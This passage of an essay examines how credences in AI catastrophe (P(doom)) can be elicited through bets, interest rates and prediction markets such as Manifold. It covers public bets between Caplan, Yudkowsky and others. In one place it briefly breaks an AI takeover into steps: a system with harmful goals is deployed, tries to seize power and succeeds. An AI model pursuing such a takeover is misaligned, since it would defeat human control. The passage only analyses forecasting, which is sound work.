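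The statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made a similar point in 1990 using currencies. In a simplified version, a dollar will buy 100 yen if some event happens and 150 yen if it doesn't. A person who is indifferent between winning $1 if it happens and $1 if it doesn't seems to have a credence of 50%. But she must also be indifferent between winning 100 yen if it happens and 150 yen if it doesn't. An interviewer who assumed that yen kept a constant value would conclude that her credence was 60%. The interviewer can't tell from her choices which currency to use.

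In *Probabilities and Beliefs*, Edi Karni (1996) argued that standard definitions of probability based on choices tacitly assume, by convention, that a prize's value doesn't depend on which event occurs. This is reasonable for the release of an AI model but plainly false for extinction. Leonard Savage, who developed the standard theory for deriving probabilities from choices, told Robert Aumann in a letter that the problem was serious but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Several solutions have since been proposed, but Tsakas notes that none has become the accepted standard.

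### Attempts to recover the credence

The bet could offer Clara a prize that she can enjoy before the catastrophe, but nobody knows in 2026 whether she has won. Real bets can get around this by paying one side in advance. In a thought experiment, an infallible oracle could look ahead to 2036 and give her $100 today if the catastrophe is coming. The money would buy the same things today whether or not the catastrophe was coming, but she would learn from receiving it that it was. She might dread the news, or she might find it useful because she could stop saving for retirement. Either way, the ticket's value to her would again depend on more than her credence. The oracle could hide the news by handing out many $100 gifts at random, but the question would then be hard to follow.

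Another thought experiment replaces Clara with a spectator on a distant planet who has all of her evidence, cares nothing about humanity, and can spend the prize whatever happens on Earth. For the spectator, m_D equals m_S, so the matching share of marked balls equals the credence. But Clara can only answer for the spectator by asking herself how likely she thinks the catastrophe is. Imagining the spectator may help her set aside her fears and her finances, but she is then reporting her credence directly instead of revealing it through a choice.

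Economists have tried to measure the value of money in each world separately. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, added people's preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution to their actual preferences. The interviewer might ask Clara how much money in surviving worlds she would give up for an extra $20 in doomed ones if the chance of catastrophe were 50%. If she says $1, a dollar in a doomed world is worth one-twentieth as much to her as a dollar in a surviving one. Multiplying her betting odds of 1 to 80 by 20 gives odds of 1 to 4, or a credence of 20%.

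The result depends heavily on her answer to that second question. If she valued a doomed-world dollar at one-tenth, her calculated credence would be 11%, and at one-fortieth it would be 33%. To answer the question, she also has to say what she would choose if she held a belief she doesn't hold. Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond choices in this way. Even then, he finds, the interviewer can discover that the devastated Mr Smith said 0% because of his values and not his beliefs, but can't discover what he believes. The same is true when the outcome in question is extinction.

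Larger prizes don't solve the problem either, because no payment is large enough to matter to someone who will be dead. *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (Karni, 1999) describes an experiment for people whose preferences depend on the outcome. According to Tsakas, its results approach a person's credence only as the payments become arbitrarily large, so the experimenter needs either a huge budget or hypothetical payments.

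**Comparing two equally deadly events.** The value of money cancels out if both tickets pay only in worlds where money is worth the same. Suppose one ticket pays if AI kills nearly everyone and the other pays the same prize if an engineered pandemic does. Each dollar of prize is worth Clara's credence in the event times m_D, so she will prefer the ticket on the event she thinks more likely. Adding a draw from an urn can show how much more likely she thinks it is. If she is indifferent between the pandemic ticket and an AI ticket that pays only if she also draws a marked ball, and one ball in four is marked, she thinks the AI catastrophe is four times as likely as the pandemic.

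This gives only a ratio, so Clara's credences could be 20% and 5%, or 0.2% and 0.05%. To turn the ratio into a probability, she needs a comparison event whose probability she already knows, and the best-understood ones are extremely rare. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* puts existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about one in a million over the next century. Someone who gave AI catastrophe a 10% probability would need an urn with one marked ball in 100,000 to make that comparison. If nobody would survive either event, both tickets are worthless and she has no reason to prefer one.

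Tsakas found a way to get a probability from comparisons like these. He imagines a woman whose husband is paralysed and who would value money much more if he recovered. The husband enters a trial in which he has a 50% chance of getting a new drug and otherwise gets a placebo. The interviewer asks her how likely he is to have got the drug if he recovers, and how likely if he doesn't. Given his health, she doesn't care which he got, so within each question money is worth the same to her whether he got the drug or the placebo.

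In an earlier version of the paper, Tsakas (2023) supposes that she answers 80% if he recovers and 40% if he doesn't. Her answers must average to the known 50%, so her credence in his recovery must be 25%, since 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%. The same figures imply a credence of 10% that he would recover without the drug. Her insurance choices had implied 90%, assuming money was worth the same to her either way.

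For AI, the interviewer would need an event that has a known probability and also affects the risk. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a government funds a large safety programme. Clara thinks there is a 49% chance that the programme was funded if the catastrophe happens, and a 50.1% chance if it doesn't. Those answers imply a credence of 9% in the catastrophe. Changing 50.1% to 50.2% would raise that to 17%, and nobody can judge these probabilities to a tenth of a percentage point. The question that assumes a catastrophe also offers no incentive if the catastrophe kills everyone.

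The interviewer can drop the imaginary prize and ask Clara which event she thinks is more likely. Staël von Holstein and Matheson began with that question and turned it into a choice of bets only when that helped. Economists usually prefer bets because a person who stakes money on a belief shows that she is prepared to act on it. But Clara stakes nothing in a hypothetical bet, so little is lost by removing the prize, and m_D and m_S no longer matter. For extinction, this is the best available method. The prediction-market framing of P(doom) is therefore not literal, because the price a person names for a ticket on extinction expresses her credence and not what she would actually pay.

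### Very small probabilities

The wheel is little help to someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000, because the orange sector would be too thin to see. Staël von Holstein and Matheson suggested comparing rare events with runs of coin tosses, poker hands, or a single square chosen at random from a chart of a million. An interviewer can arrange such events in order of probability.

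| Reference event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Two dice both show six | 1 in 36 |
| Ten coin tosses in a row come up heads | 1 in 1,024 |
| Five cards from a shuffled pack make a straight flush (royal flushes included) | About 1 in 65,000 |
| One chosen square comes up out of a million | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Someone who thinks the catastrophe is less likely than rolling a double six but more likely than flipping ten heads in a row gives it a probability between 0.1% and 2.8%. The interviewer can narrow this range by marking squares on the chart, where 5,000 squares represent 0.5%.

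The choice of scale can change people's answers enormously. The college graduates in the 2022 tournament gave human extinction a median probability of 5% when asked for percentages and 1 in 15 million when asked for odds. The odds format also came with examples of rare events, so it isn't clear which change mattered more. Examples such as a lightning death could have pulled answers down, and a percentage scale could have pushed them up, so the lower figure isn't necessarily better.

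Experts may be less easily swayed by the format. In a discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant argued that most of the tournament's experts already had views about the risks and that its superforecasters were used to working with probabilities. Another replied that an effect a hundred times smaller would still transform the results. If the odds format lowered experts' answers by a factor of 10,000, the median probability of extinction from AI among the tournament's AI experts would fall from 3% to three in a million. That is speculation, but ruling it out would require an experiment that randomly assigned experts to the two formats.

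The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, described a further difficulty in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*: people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but greatly overestimate their probability when asked to think about them. Schley, Chan and colleagues (2020) offer a possible explanation in *How Categorization Shapes the Probability Weighting Function*. They argue that people overweight small probabilities because they sort events into "not happening", "a chance" and "happening". Asking about extinction could move it from the first category to the second, where one in a million and one in a hundred may feel similar.

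### Splitting the catastrophe into parts

Staël von Holstein and Matheson found it generally more effective to split a rare event into a sequence of more likely ones than to ask for its probability directly. For an AI takeover, the steps might be that somebody builds a sufficiently capable system, it has harmful goals, people deploy it, it tries to seize power, and it succeeds. The person must judge the probability of each step assuming that the earlier ones have happened. If they give 60% to each of the five, the product is about 8%.

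Each of those numbers is within the wheel's range, but errors compound when the numbers are multiplied. Raising all five answers from 60% to 70% raises the product from 8% to 17%. The person also has to add the probability of any catastrophe that would bypass one of the steps, such as a disaster during training before anyone deploys the system.

Splitting an event into the different ways it could happen tends to raise the probability people give it. In a study published in 1994, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford undergraduates to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen person who had died in the United States the previous year had died of a given cause. The average estimate for natural causes was 58%, but when students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%. The total for unnatural causes rose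 from 32% to 53% when they were split into accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes.

The true shares were about 92% for natural causes and 8% for unnatural ones, so splitting moved the total closer to the truth for natural causes and further from it for unnatural ones. Extinction might resemble either case, so the higher total someone gets by listing several routes to it is not necessarily more accurate.

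Leaving routes off the list causes a different error. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. People who saw the full diagram gave about 8% to "all other problems". Another group saw a diagram with several major causes removed. They should have given about 47% to "all other problems" to cover the missing causes, but they gave only 14%. A researcher who adds up the routes to catastrophe that she can think of may leave too little probability for the ones she can't. An interviewer can ask her for the total first and the parts afterwards, then ask her to explain any gap between the total and the sum of the parts before she settles on a number.

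## Making real bets when one side cannot collect

Unlike a hypothetical bet, a real bet on human extinction has to work even though nobody could collect after extinction. The standard solution is for the sceptic to pay first. The pessimist can spend the money before any extinction, and if humanity still exists on an agreed date, she pays back more than she received.

The best-known bet of this kind is between Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the most pessimistic people in AI safety. In January 2017 Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless unaligned AI ends the world before 1 January 2030.

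Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the full terms, which avoid many of the usual disputes over settlement. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", so he would win even if AI had taken control but spared some people. A third party acceptable to both men would judge any ambiguous case, and their heirs can inherit the bet. The bet therefore covers a narrow version of P(doom), with a strict outcome, a stated cause and a 13-year deadline.

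### What accepting the bet implies

Write X for the sum paid in advance, Y for the repayment after removing inflation, T for the number of years between them, and p for the pessimist's credence that a catastrophe will cancel the repayment. Let r be the yearly rate, after inflation, at which she discounts later money. She receives X for certain and expects to repay Y with probability 1 − p. On average she gains if

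X ≥ (1 − p)·Y / (1 + r)^T, which is the same as p ≥ 1 − X·(1 + r)^T / Y.

For Yudkowsky, X is 100, Y is 200 and T is 13. If r is 2%, (1 + r)^T is about 1.29, so p must be at least 1 − 129/200, or about 35%. Caplan gains on average if his own credence is below about 35% and he uses the same discount rate.

| Yearly discount rate after inflation | Lowest credence at which Yudkowsky gains |
|---|---|
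| 0% | 50% |
| 0.92% | 44% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 3% | 27% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

The second row uses the average 2017 yield on inflation-indexed 30-year US government bonds, from FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). In the bottom row, $100 doubles in 13 years without any catastrophe. Caplan saw the bet mainly as a wager that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would stay below 5.5%.

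The result is a lower bound, because people with credences of 36% and 99% would both accept these terms. To find Yudkowsky's actual credence, someone would have to raise the repayment until he refused. If the most he would promise in return for $100 were $1,290, his credence would be 90% at a 2% discount rate.

### Other reasons to accept

Even the lower bound holds only if Yudkowsky couldn't get the money more cheaply elsewhere. An ordinary loan also goes unpaid if everyone dies. If he could borrow $100 until 2030 at 2% after inflation, he would owe $129 if the world survived, instead of $200, so the loan would be better than the bet whatever his credence. If his only other source of credit charged 10% after inflation, he would owe $345, and the bet would be cheaper than the loan even if he thought extinction was impossible. Whether someone with access to loans accepts the bet may therefore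 depend only on what the loans cost.

The bound also falls if the pessimist might fail to repay. If Yudkowsky thought there was a 20% chance that he wouldn't pay even if the world survived, a credence of 19% would be enough for him to gain from the bet at the 2% rate. He might also expect survivors to be rich, which would make a dollar matter less to him in 2030. If it mattered only half as much, before discounting for time, he would gain at any credence.

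Money may not have been the point, since only $100 was at stake. Caplan had a perfect record in public bets, and the terms required his announcement to mention that Yudkowsky was "trying to exploit Bryan's amazing bet-winning abilities" to help save the world. The publicity was probably worth more than $100 to both men. Larger stakes would make the price matter more, but the sceptic would also worry more about default, because the other bettor has little reason to save.

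### Later bets, and bets on timelines

Nobody else took Caplan's bet until 2026, when Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, accepted $250. He will owe $500 plus inflation if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). Because Colbourn has less than four years to repay, he is in effect borrowing at 19% a year or more after inflation, compared with about 5.5% for Yudkowsky. At a 2% discount rate, he expects to gain only if he thinks the chance of the world ending by that date is above about 46%.

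Colbourn had already made a larger bet in 2024. His opponent, who put the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year, gave €10,000 to PauseAI, and Colbourn agreed to pay back €20,000 plus inflation if he or his heirs were alive at the end of 2027. In the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn wrote that the only loans he could get were backed by cryptocurrency and cost about 10%. Such a loan is a poor substitute for the bet because it would lock up assets he could otherwise sell and spend. But he also mentioned the bet's signalling value, which he thought would be higher against an opponent who wasn't already concerned about AI. Signalling value is a reason to accept worse odds than his credence would justify.

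Other bettors avoid the collection problem by betting on how fast AI will advance. In December 2024 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, bet the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that by the end of 2027 AI would manage at least eight of ten difficult tasks, such as making Nobel-calibre discoveries. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus will give $2,000 if Brundage wins, so Brundage breaks even at a credence of 91%. Both expect to be around to pay, and the odds give a clearer bound on credence than Yudkowsky's because neither lends the other money. But the bet doesn't measure belief in catastrophe, since someone who thinks AI will do all ten tasks and remain perfectly safe would also take Brundage's side.

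Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a bet on an outcome closer to catastrophe. He wins $5,000 if AI's sceptics prove badly wrong about the economy by the end of 2044. A fourfold rise in world output is one qualifying condition. Caplan is both his opponent and the judge. Caplan explains in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky expects dramatic change but hasn't decided whether it will be good or bad. A win would show that Karnofsky was right about the size of the change, but $5,000 might be worth very little to him by then.

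### What interest rates should show

Anyone who saves money also gives something up now in return for a payment that is useful only if they survive. If many people expected to die soon, they would save less and borrow more, and lenders could charge higher interest. In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this to ask whether investors believed in transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Their starting point was the Ramsey rule:

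r = ρ + σg.

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future (including for the chance that they will be dead), g is the expected growth of consumption, and σ is how strongly people want to keep their consumption steady over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, raising growth from 2% to 30% raises the interest rate from 3% to 31%. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to be dead.

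If someone has probability 1 − p of being alive to repay or collect after T years, the risk of extinction alone multiplies the yearly interest factor they need by (1 − p)^(−1/T).

| Chance of extinction within ten years | Added to the yearly real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 1 percentage point |
| 20% | About 2 points |
| 50% | About 7 points |
| 90% | About 26 points |

When Caplan announced the Colbourn bet, he added a complaint that he had never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last few years, as he thinks sincere doomers obviously would. The same figures show why a sincere doomer might not. A person with a credence of 90% should readily take an ordinary bank loan. But for a person with a credence of 10%, borrowing is worth only about one percentage point a year more than it would be otherwise, and she will probably have to repay the loan.

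Chow and colleagues put a widely used forecast of AI progress into a fuller version of the model. In this version, the yearly chance of transformative AI started at 2% and later rose to 4%. Its arrival had a 15% chance of causing extinction and otherwise raised growth to 30% a year. The model produced a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. They concluded that either investors thought transformative AI was a long way off, or the market was wrong and believers could profit by betting that rates would rise. They noted that Paul Christiano had written that he was or had been betting against 30-year government bonds.

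The model is far less informative about P(doom). Raising the chance that transformative AI is unaligned from 0% to 100% increased the predicted interest rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. The change is small because an extra dollar would be worth almost as little to someone made very rich by years of 30% growth as to someone who had died. So even if interest rates accurately reflected investors' beliefs about when transformative AI will come, they would barely indicate whether investors expected to survive it.

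Some evidence suggests that people save less when they expect to die sooner. Chow and colleagues cite studies in which Malawians saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy, and in which people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In both cases, people had good evidence about their own risk of death. Chow and colleagues found essentially no research on how interest rates respond to a risk of human extinction.

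### Why investors might not correct the rate

An investor who thinks the market is wrong can usually profit by trading against it, and her trades help correct the price. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* disputes that this works for AI. (The EMH, or efficient-market hypothesis, holds that prices reflect all public information.) It argues that a bet on early transformative AI ties up the bettor's money until the money is worthless to her, because she is either dead or so rich that it hardly matters. She does better by spending more now, but one person's spending can't move interest rates. A commenter on Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* wrote that no analyst gets paid to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%.

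Chow and colleagues accept part of this objection. If AI killed everyone overnight, bond prices might never adjust and the trade would never pay. But if other investors became convinced of the danger some years before the catastrophe, rates would rise and the trader could take her profit while she could still use it. The objection is therefore stronger for sudden catastrophes than for gradual ones.

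Expecting transformative AI might not raise interest rates. People who fear a disaster they might survive have a reason to save more, which pushes rates down. The economist Caleb Maresca has obtained both results in different models. In Maresca (2025), *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, households compete to own a share of the future AI economy, and one-year rates reach 10–16%. In a later paper described by Blockworks, the rate on safe loans falls almost to zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. A low interest rate is weak evidence about investors' beliefs if reasonable models predict opposite effects of those beliefs on rates.

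### What rates have done since 2022

The 30-year US real rate has risen from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to about 3%. It was 2.75% on 31 March 2026, when Halperin discussed it in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He thought this was high by recent standards but far below what investors would demand if they shared the expectations about AI common in San Francisco. At an auction on 20 August the rate reached 2.973%, the highest for a 30-year inflation-protected bond since 2001, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026).

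Anyone who bet against long-term bonds at the end of 2022 has probably done well. A rise of 1.4 percentage points cuts the price of a typical fund of long-dated inflation-protected bonds by roughly 28%, before the costs of holding the bet. But rates can rise for reasons that have nothing to do with doom or explosive growth:

- Large technology companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August 2026, double the total for all of 2025, and investors wanted higher returns to keep buying. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reports this alongside heavy government borrowing.
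- Real rates jumped after the United States announced new tariffs and again after its war with Iran began, as Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows.
- Government deficits may matter more than AI. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, points out that long-term rates hardly moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November.

That last test is not decisive, because investors could rush into government bonds for safety in any stock-market fall, pushing yields down. MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) gives this as the reason yields fell during an AI sell-off in October.

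Studies of interest rates around AI model releases give better evidence. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines 30 releases by four leading AI companies between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) measures how estimates of the long-run real rate changed in three-day periods around AI releases. The estimates have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points during those periods.

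This is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument predicts. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release made investors expect either slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome, which includes both extinction and unlimited abundance. Faster AI progress seems unlikely to have reassured investors about extinction. Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations unrelated to extinction. For example, AI might make government debt safer by raising future tax revenue, or it might enrich wealthy households that save much of what they gain. The studies suggest that investors take AI seriously, but don't yield a market estimate of P(doom).

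### Why pessimists don't bet against the stock market

The economist Tyler Cowen has repeatedly asked why people who fear AI catastrophe don't bet on falling share prices. The journalist Tom Chivers replied that he expects AI to boost the economy enormously, with a smaller chance that it kills everyone, so betting against shares would lose money in the first case and be pointless in the second. Cowen answers in *Mistakes in financial economics* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) that Chivers could keep his shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which pay out if the market crashes. He argues that most bad scenarios include a period of alarm in which the options would pay out before everyone died.

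The value of this advice depends on the pessimist's credence. Suppose an option costs $5,000 and pays $100,000 if the market crashes within a year, which is a fair price if the chance of a crash is 5%. Clara, who gives a 20% chance to catastrophe by the end of 2036, puts the yearly risk at about 2%. If there is a 50% chance that a catastrophe would be preceded by a crash early enough for her to collect, she should raise the chance of a crash from 5% to 6%, which makes the option worth $6,000 to her. Sellers usually charge more than the fair price for this kind of protection, which could wipe out her gain, and she might have only months to spend a payout that came before a catastrophe. If she gave catastrophe a 90% chance instead of 20%, the option would be worth about $15,000. Cowen's challenge is therefore serious for people who think catastrophe is very likely and expect some warning, but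 not for someone in Clara's position.

Some pessimists expect a catastrophe to come without warning, and so without markets falling first. In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), Cowen observes that this means neither events nor the pessimists' own arguments will persuade the investors who set prices. That should trouble a pessimist who thinks the evidence is already overwhelming, but it needn't trouble one who thinks the risk is 10%, because an investor she persuaded might still have good reason to hold shares.

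Many people who worry about AI have invested in its success. Yglesias (2026) writes in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that their advice to him was mostly optimistic, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. He explains that they expect AI to transform the economy and also see some chance that it will kill everyone, and only the first belief matters much to an investor. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance could therefore sensibly own the same shares as someone who gives it none. Yglesias finds it "a little embarrassing" that the worriers' position isn't easier to distinguish from optimism about AI. Cowen gives such purchases little weight, since shares can earn a normal return even if the buyer's reasoning is wrong.

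## Running a market on a claim that may never be settled

Caplan could pay Yudkowsky in advance because the two men negotiated their own terms. A prediction market can't pay pessimists in advance, because it sells everyone identical shares and pays only at settlement. People have still set up many markets on human extinction, mostly on Manifold, a site where anyone can write a question and traders use a play currency called mana. One of the busiest is on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100. In June 2026 its price was 14% and 814 people had traded in it, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a page that tracks the markets of its author, James Dillard. Traders with almost any beliefs about AI could have produced that price, so it isn't a reliable measure of the crowd's P(doom).

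### From the rules to a price

The creator of a market first has to write its rules. In Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?*, a user called jack ruled that NO wins if at least one biological human is alive anywhere in the observable universe on 1 January 2030. When a trader complained that the rules didn't say YES would win if everyone died, jack replied that this was certainly the intention but that nobody could promise to carry it out. YES holders might still collect, jack noted, if everyone had uploaded their minds to computers, because no biological humans would remain but the uploaded winners could receive their mana.

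Manifold's software raises a market's price when someone buys YES and lowers it when someone buys NO. At a price of 10%, a YES share costs 0.10 mana, a NO share costs 0.90, and the winning share pays 1. Apart from uploaded minds, no one could ever collect on YES, because it wins only if humanity goes extinct. A trader who cares only about profit should therefore buy NO at any price below 1, even if she thinks extinction is 60% likely. If all traders behaved like this, the YES price would fall almost to zero whatever they believed.

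Polymarket and Kalshi, the best-known real-money prediction markets, don't offer bets on whether humanity will go extinct by a given date. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* suggests that the apparently free profit from betting NO is a large part of the reason.

### What waiting does to the price

Buying NO ties up money until settlement. Suppose a trader can earn 5% a year elsewhere. A certain payment of $1 four years from now is then worth $1/1.05⁴, or $0.82, today, so she won't pay more than $0.82 for a NO share even if she is sure that humanity will survive. NO costs $1 minus the YES price, so she has no reason to buy it until YES rises above $0.18. With four years to go, the YES price can therefore stay as high as about 18% even if the true probability is zero.

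If money invested elsewhere earns an annual return of r and the market settles in T years, the highest sustainable YES price is 1 − 1/(1 + r)^T.

| Time to settlement | 2% a year elsewhere | 5% a year elsewhere | 10% a year elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| 4 years | 8% | 18% | 32% |
| 10 years | 18% | 39% | 61% |
| 73 years (to 2100) | 76% | 97% | 99.9% |

Mana earns no bank interest, but a skilled trader can often make more than 5% a year in other markets. The 14% price in Dillard's market is far below the ceiling in every column, so nobody has a financial reason to correct it.

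The ceiling doesn't depend on what the trader thinks about AI. Savings and NO shares are both useless if everyone dies, so someone putting money aside until 2030 only needs to compare what each would pay if humanity survives. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 60% would therefore switch from savings to NO at the same price as someone who puts it at zero. The ceiling also falls as settlement approaches. A market with a year to run should trade below about 5%, however dangerous AI has become by then.

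Waiting also distorts prices when either side of a claim could be paid. Suppose every trader gives an ordinary event a 5% chance, settlement is four years away and money earns 5% a year elsewhere. A payout of 1 at settlement is then worth about 0.82 today, so traders will buy YES only below about 4% (0.82 × 5%) and NO only when YES is above about 22% (1 − 0.82 × 95%). The price can sit anywhere in between, and nearly all of that range is above 5%. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) credits a 2012 analysis by Antweiler with explaining this asymmetry. At a price of 20%, a YES buyer ties up 0.20 and a NO buyer ties up 0.80, so waiting costs the NO buyer four times as much. As a result, unlikely events tend to trade too high.

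Markets on the Second Coming show the same effect with real money. In 2025 Polymarket users bet about $3.3 million on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. Bloomberg reported the profit on NO in *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026). PBS's *What Prediction Markets Don't Want You to Know* describes a contract of this kind that insiders called the "Jesus bond", because at a YES price of 4% a bet on NO earned about as much as US government debt. Few traders can have believed the chance was 4%. They left the price there because pushing it lower would have paid them less than lending to the government.

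Some economists now treat this discount as a normal part of every price. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) measures how far below full value contracts trade when their result is already almost certain, and converts the gap into the yearly return traders demand for waiting. It describes prices as "discounted probabilities", which combine traders' beliefs with the cost of delay, the need for cash and the risk that the platform fails.

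To compensate traders for having their money tied up, commenters on *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* proposed that platforms invest stakes in Treasury bills or stocks and pay out the returns with the winnings. This should work for a claim about an election. In an extinction market, YES can never pay out, and forgone returns are the only thing that deters traders from selling it. Paying those returns would send the price to zero instead of to anyone's credence. The price of an extinction market looks believable partly because forgone returns keep traders from pushing it down to zero.

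### Why anyone buys YES

Waiting explains why traders leave a positive price alone, but the price is positive only if somebody buys YES. One reason to buy is to resell. A trader who bought YES in Dillard's market at 10% and sold at 14% would make 40%, and she would only need to guess that other people were about to become more worried.

The resale price can depend on things unrelated to the claim. *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* argues that people who bought YES on the Second Coming were betting on the demand for cash. If NO holders later wanted their money back to bet on something else, they would sell NO, the YES price would rise, and early buyers of YES could sell at a profit. In 2026 a second market opened on whether the odds of Christ's return that year would climb above 5%. The odds in the first market then rose, and Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket* reports that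 the second market caused the rise. A trader can profit by pushing up the price in one market to win a bet on that price in another.

Other people buy YES because they believe the claim and want the price to reflect that belief. On Manifold they spend only play money to do this. Scrooge McDuck, who makes markets on AI disasters, concludes in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* that extinction markets "trade more like opinion polls", since nobody would be alive to collect on YES and NO offers a poor return.

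An extinction market is a weighted poll only when the expected settlement no longer affects anybody's trades. Dillard's market meets this condition because settlement is 73 years away and the price is far below the ceiling set by interest on NO. People choose whether to take part, and each person's opinion counts in proportion to the mana they are willing to leave in the market. If a market settles within a year or two, that ceiling is low, and the market behaves more like a bond than a poll. It is therefore no better as a measure of P(doom).

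### Settling the market some other way

Market creators have tried many ways around the missing payoff. Yudkowsky made a Manifold market on whether AI would wipe out humanity by 2030, with a rule that cancels the market in 2027, before anyone can know the answer, and returns everyone's mana. Until then, a trader who buys YES before the price rises appears richer on the site. In early 2025 the price was 13%, while an ordinary market on the same outcome and deadline stood at 5%. The rule may have caused the gap by removing some of the pressure to sell YES, or Yudkowsky's followers may just have been more likely to find his market. The rule rewards traders for predicting one another's opinions up to 2027, and what happens by 2030 has no effect on that reward.

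One market on Manifold will settle in 2100 by polling philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and any available superintelligences on what probability people should have given in 2023 to AI causing extinction or a worse fate before 2075. A YES share can therefore pay something to a living holder, or at least to her heirs. One trader objected in the comments that hindsight bias would be enormous, since people who know that a disaster didn't happen tend to think it was never likely. Another replied that historians had managed to estimate the risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis without that bias.

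Even if the experts polled in 2100 correctly discover how high the risk was, the market price will be too low, because the poll can happen only if people survive. Suppose a trader in 2023 thinks the risk is equally likely to be 90% or 1%, depending on how hard alignment is. Her credence in catastrophe is the average, 45.5%. If people survive, the chance that the risk was 90% is 0.5 × 0.10 / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.99), or about 9%. She should therefore expect the experts' answers to average about 9%, and she won't pay more than that for a share. The experts could avoid this bias by judging only what the evidence of 2023 supported, but they would have to ignore everything they had learned since.

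In a related Manifold market, *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign*, a panel in 2100 would provide a whole curve (a beta distribution) showing how plausible each probability of survival was. This would let the panel express its uncertainty, but the panel would still consist of survivors. Only three people have traded in this market.

Manifold's *Which AI future will we get?* offers five outcomes taken from an essay by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In August 2025, its 55 traders put "Paperclipalypse", meaning extinction or something similar, at 9%. The creator promises to try to settle the market, using its own probabilities as a guide unless they seem mistaken or manipulated. But if the final price decides the payout, traders profit by predicting that price, and if they all expect the same price, their trades will bring it about. Economists have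 designed formal rules that pay people based on one another's answers and try to avoid this problem, but Manifold's traders have only the creator's discretion. The creator might not be free to use it, since, as one commenter pointed out, someone in an AI dystopia would force the market to settle as "Singularia", the outcome in which AI systems rule as benevolent gods.

Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* returns all stakes if humanity is extinct. This removes the bias towards NO, because bets count only in worlds where traders can collect. But it also means the prices no longer reflect P(doom). They are conditional on survival, so people who put the chance of survival at 5% and 99% could agree on every price. If humanity survives, the creator must choose the most decisive cause, which brings back the problem of judging what would have happened otherwise.

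The creator of Manifold's *If humanity avoids AI Doom until 2060* let people trade on explanations for about a week, then cancelled the market and returned all the mana. If humanity reaches 2060, a moderator will restore everyone's positions and experts will grade each answer from 0 to 100%. This way, the 56 traders don't have to tie up their mana for decades. But the creator hoped only that the market would work like a poll weighted by spending, and later admitted they weren't sure how much insight it had produced.

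One trader complained that bad answers had no consequences and preferred a market that stays open, where people who anticipate AI developments can profit as prices change. Another thought the design was unnecessary because Manifold lent traders back part of their stakes each day, which would leave only about 9% tied up after two months. A third replied that Manifold had capped these loans.

### Yudkowsky's market on a good outcome

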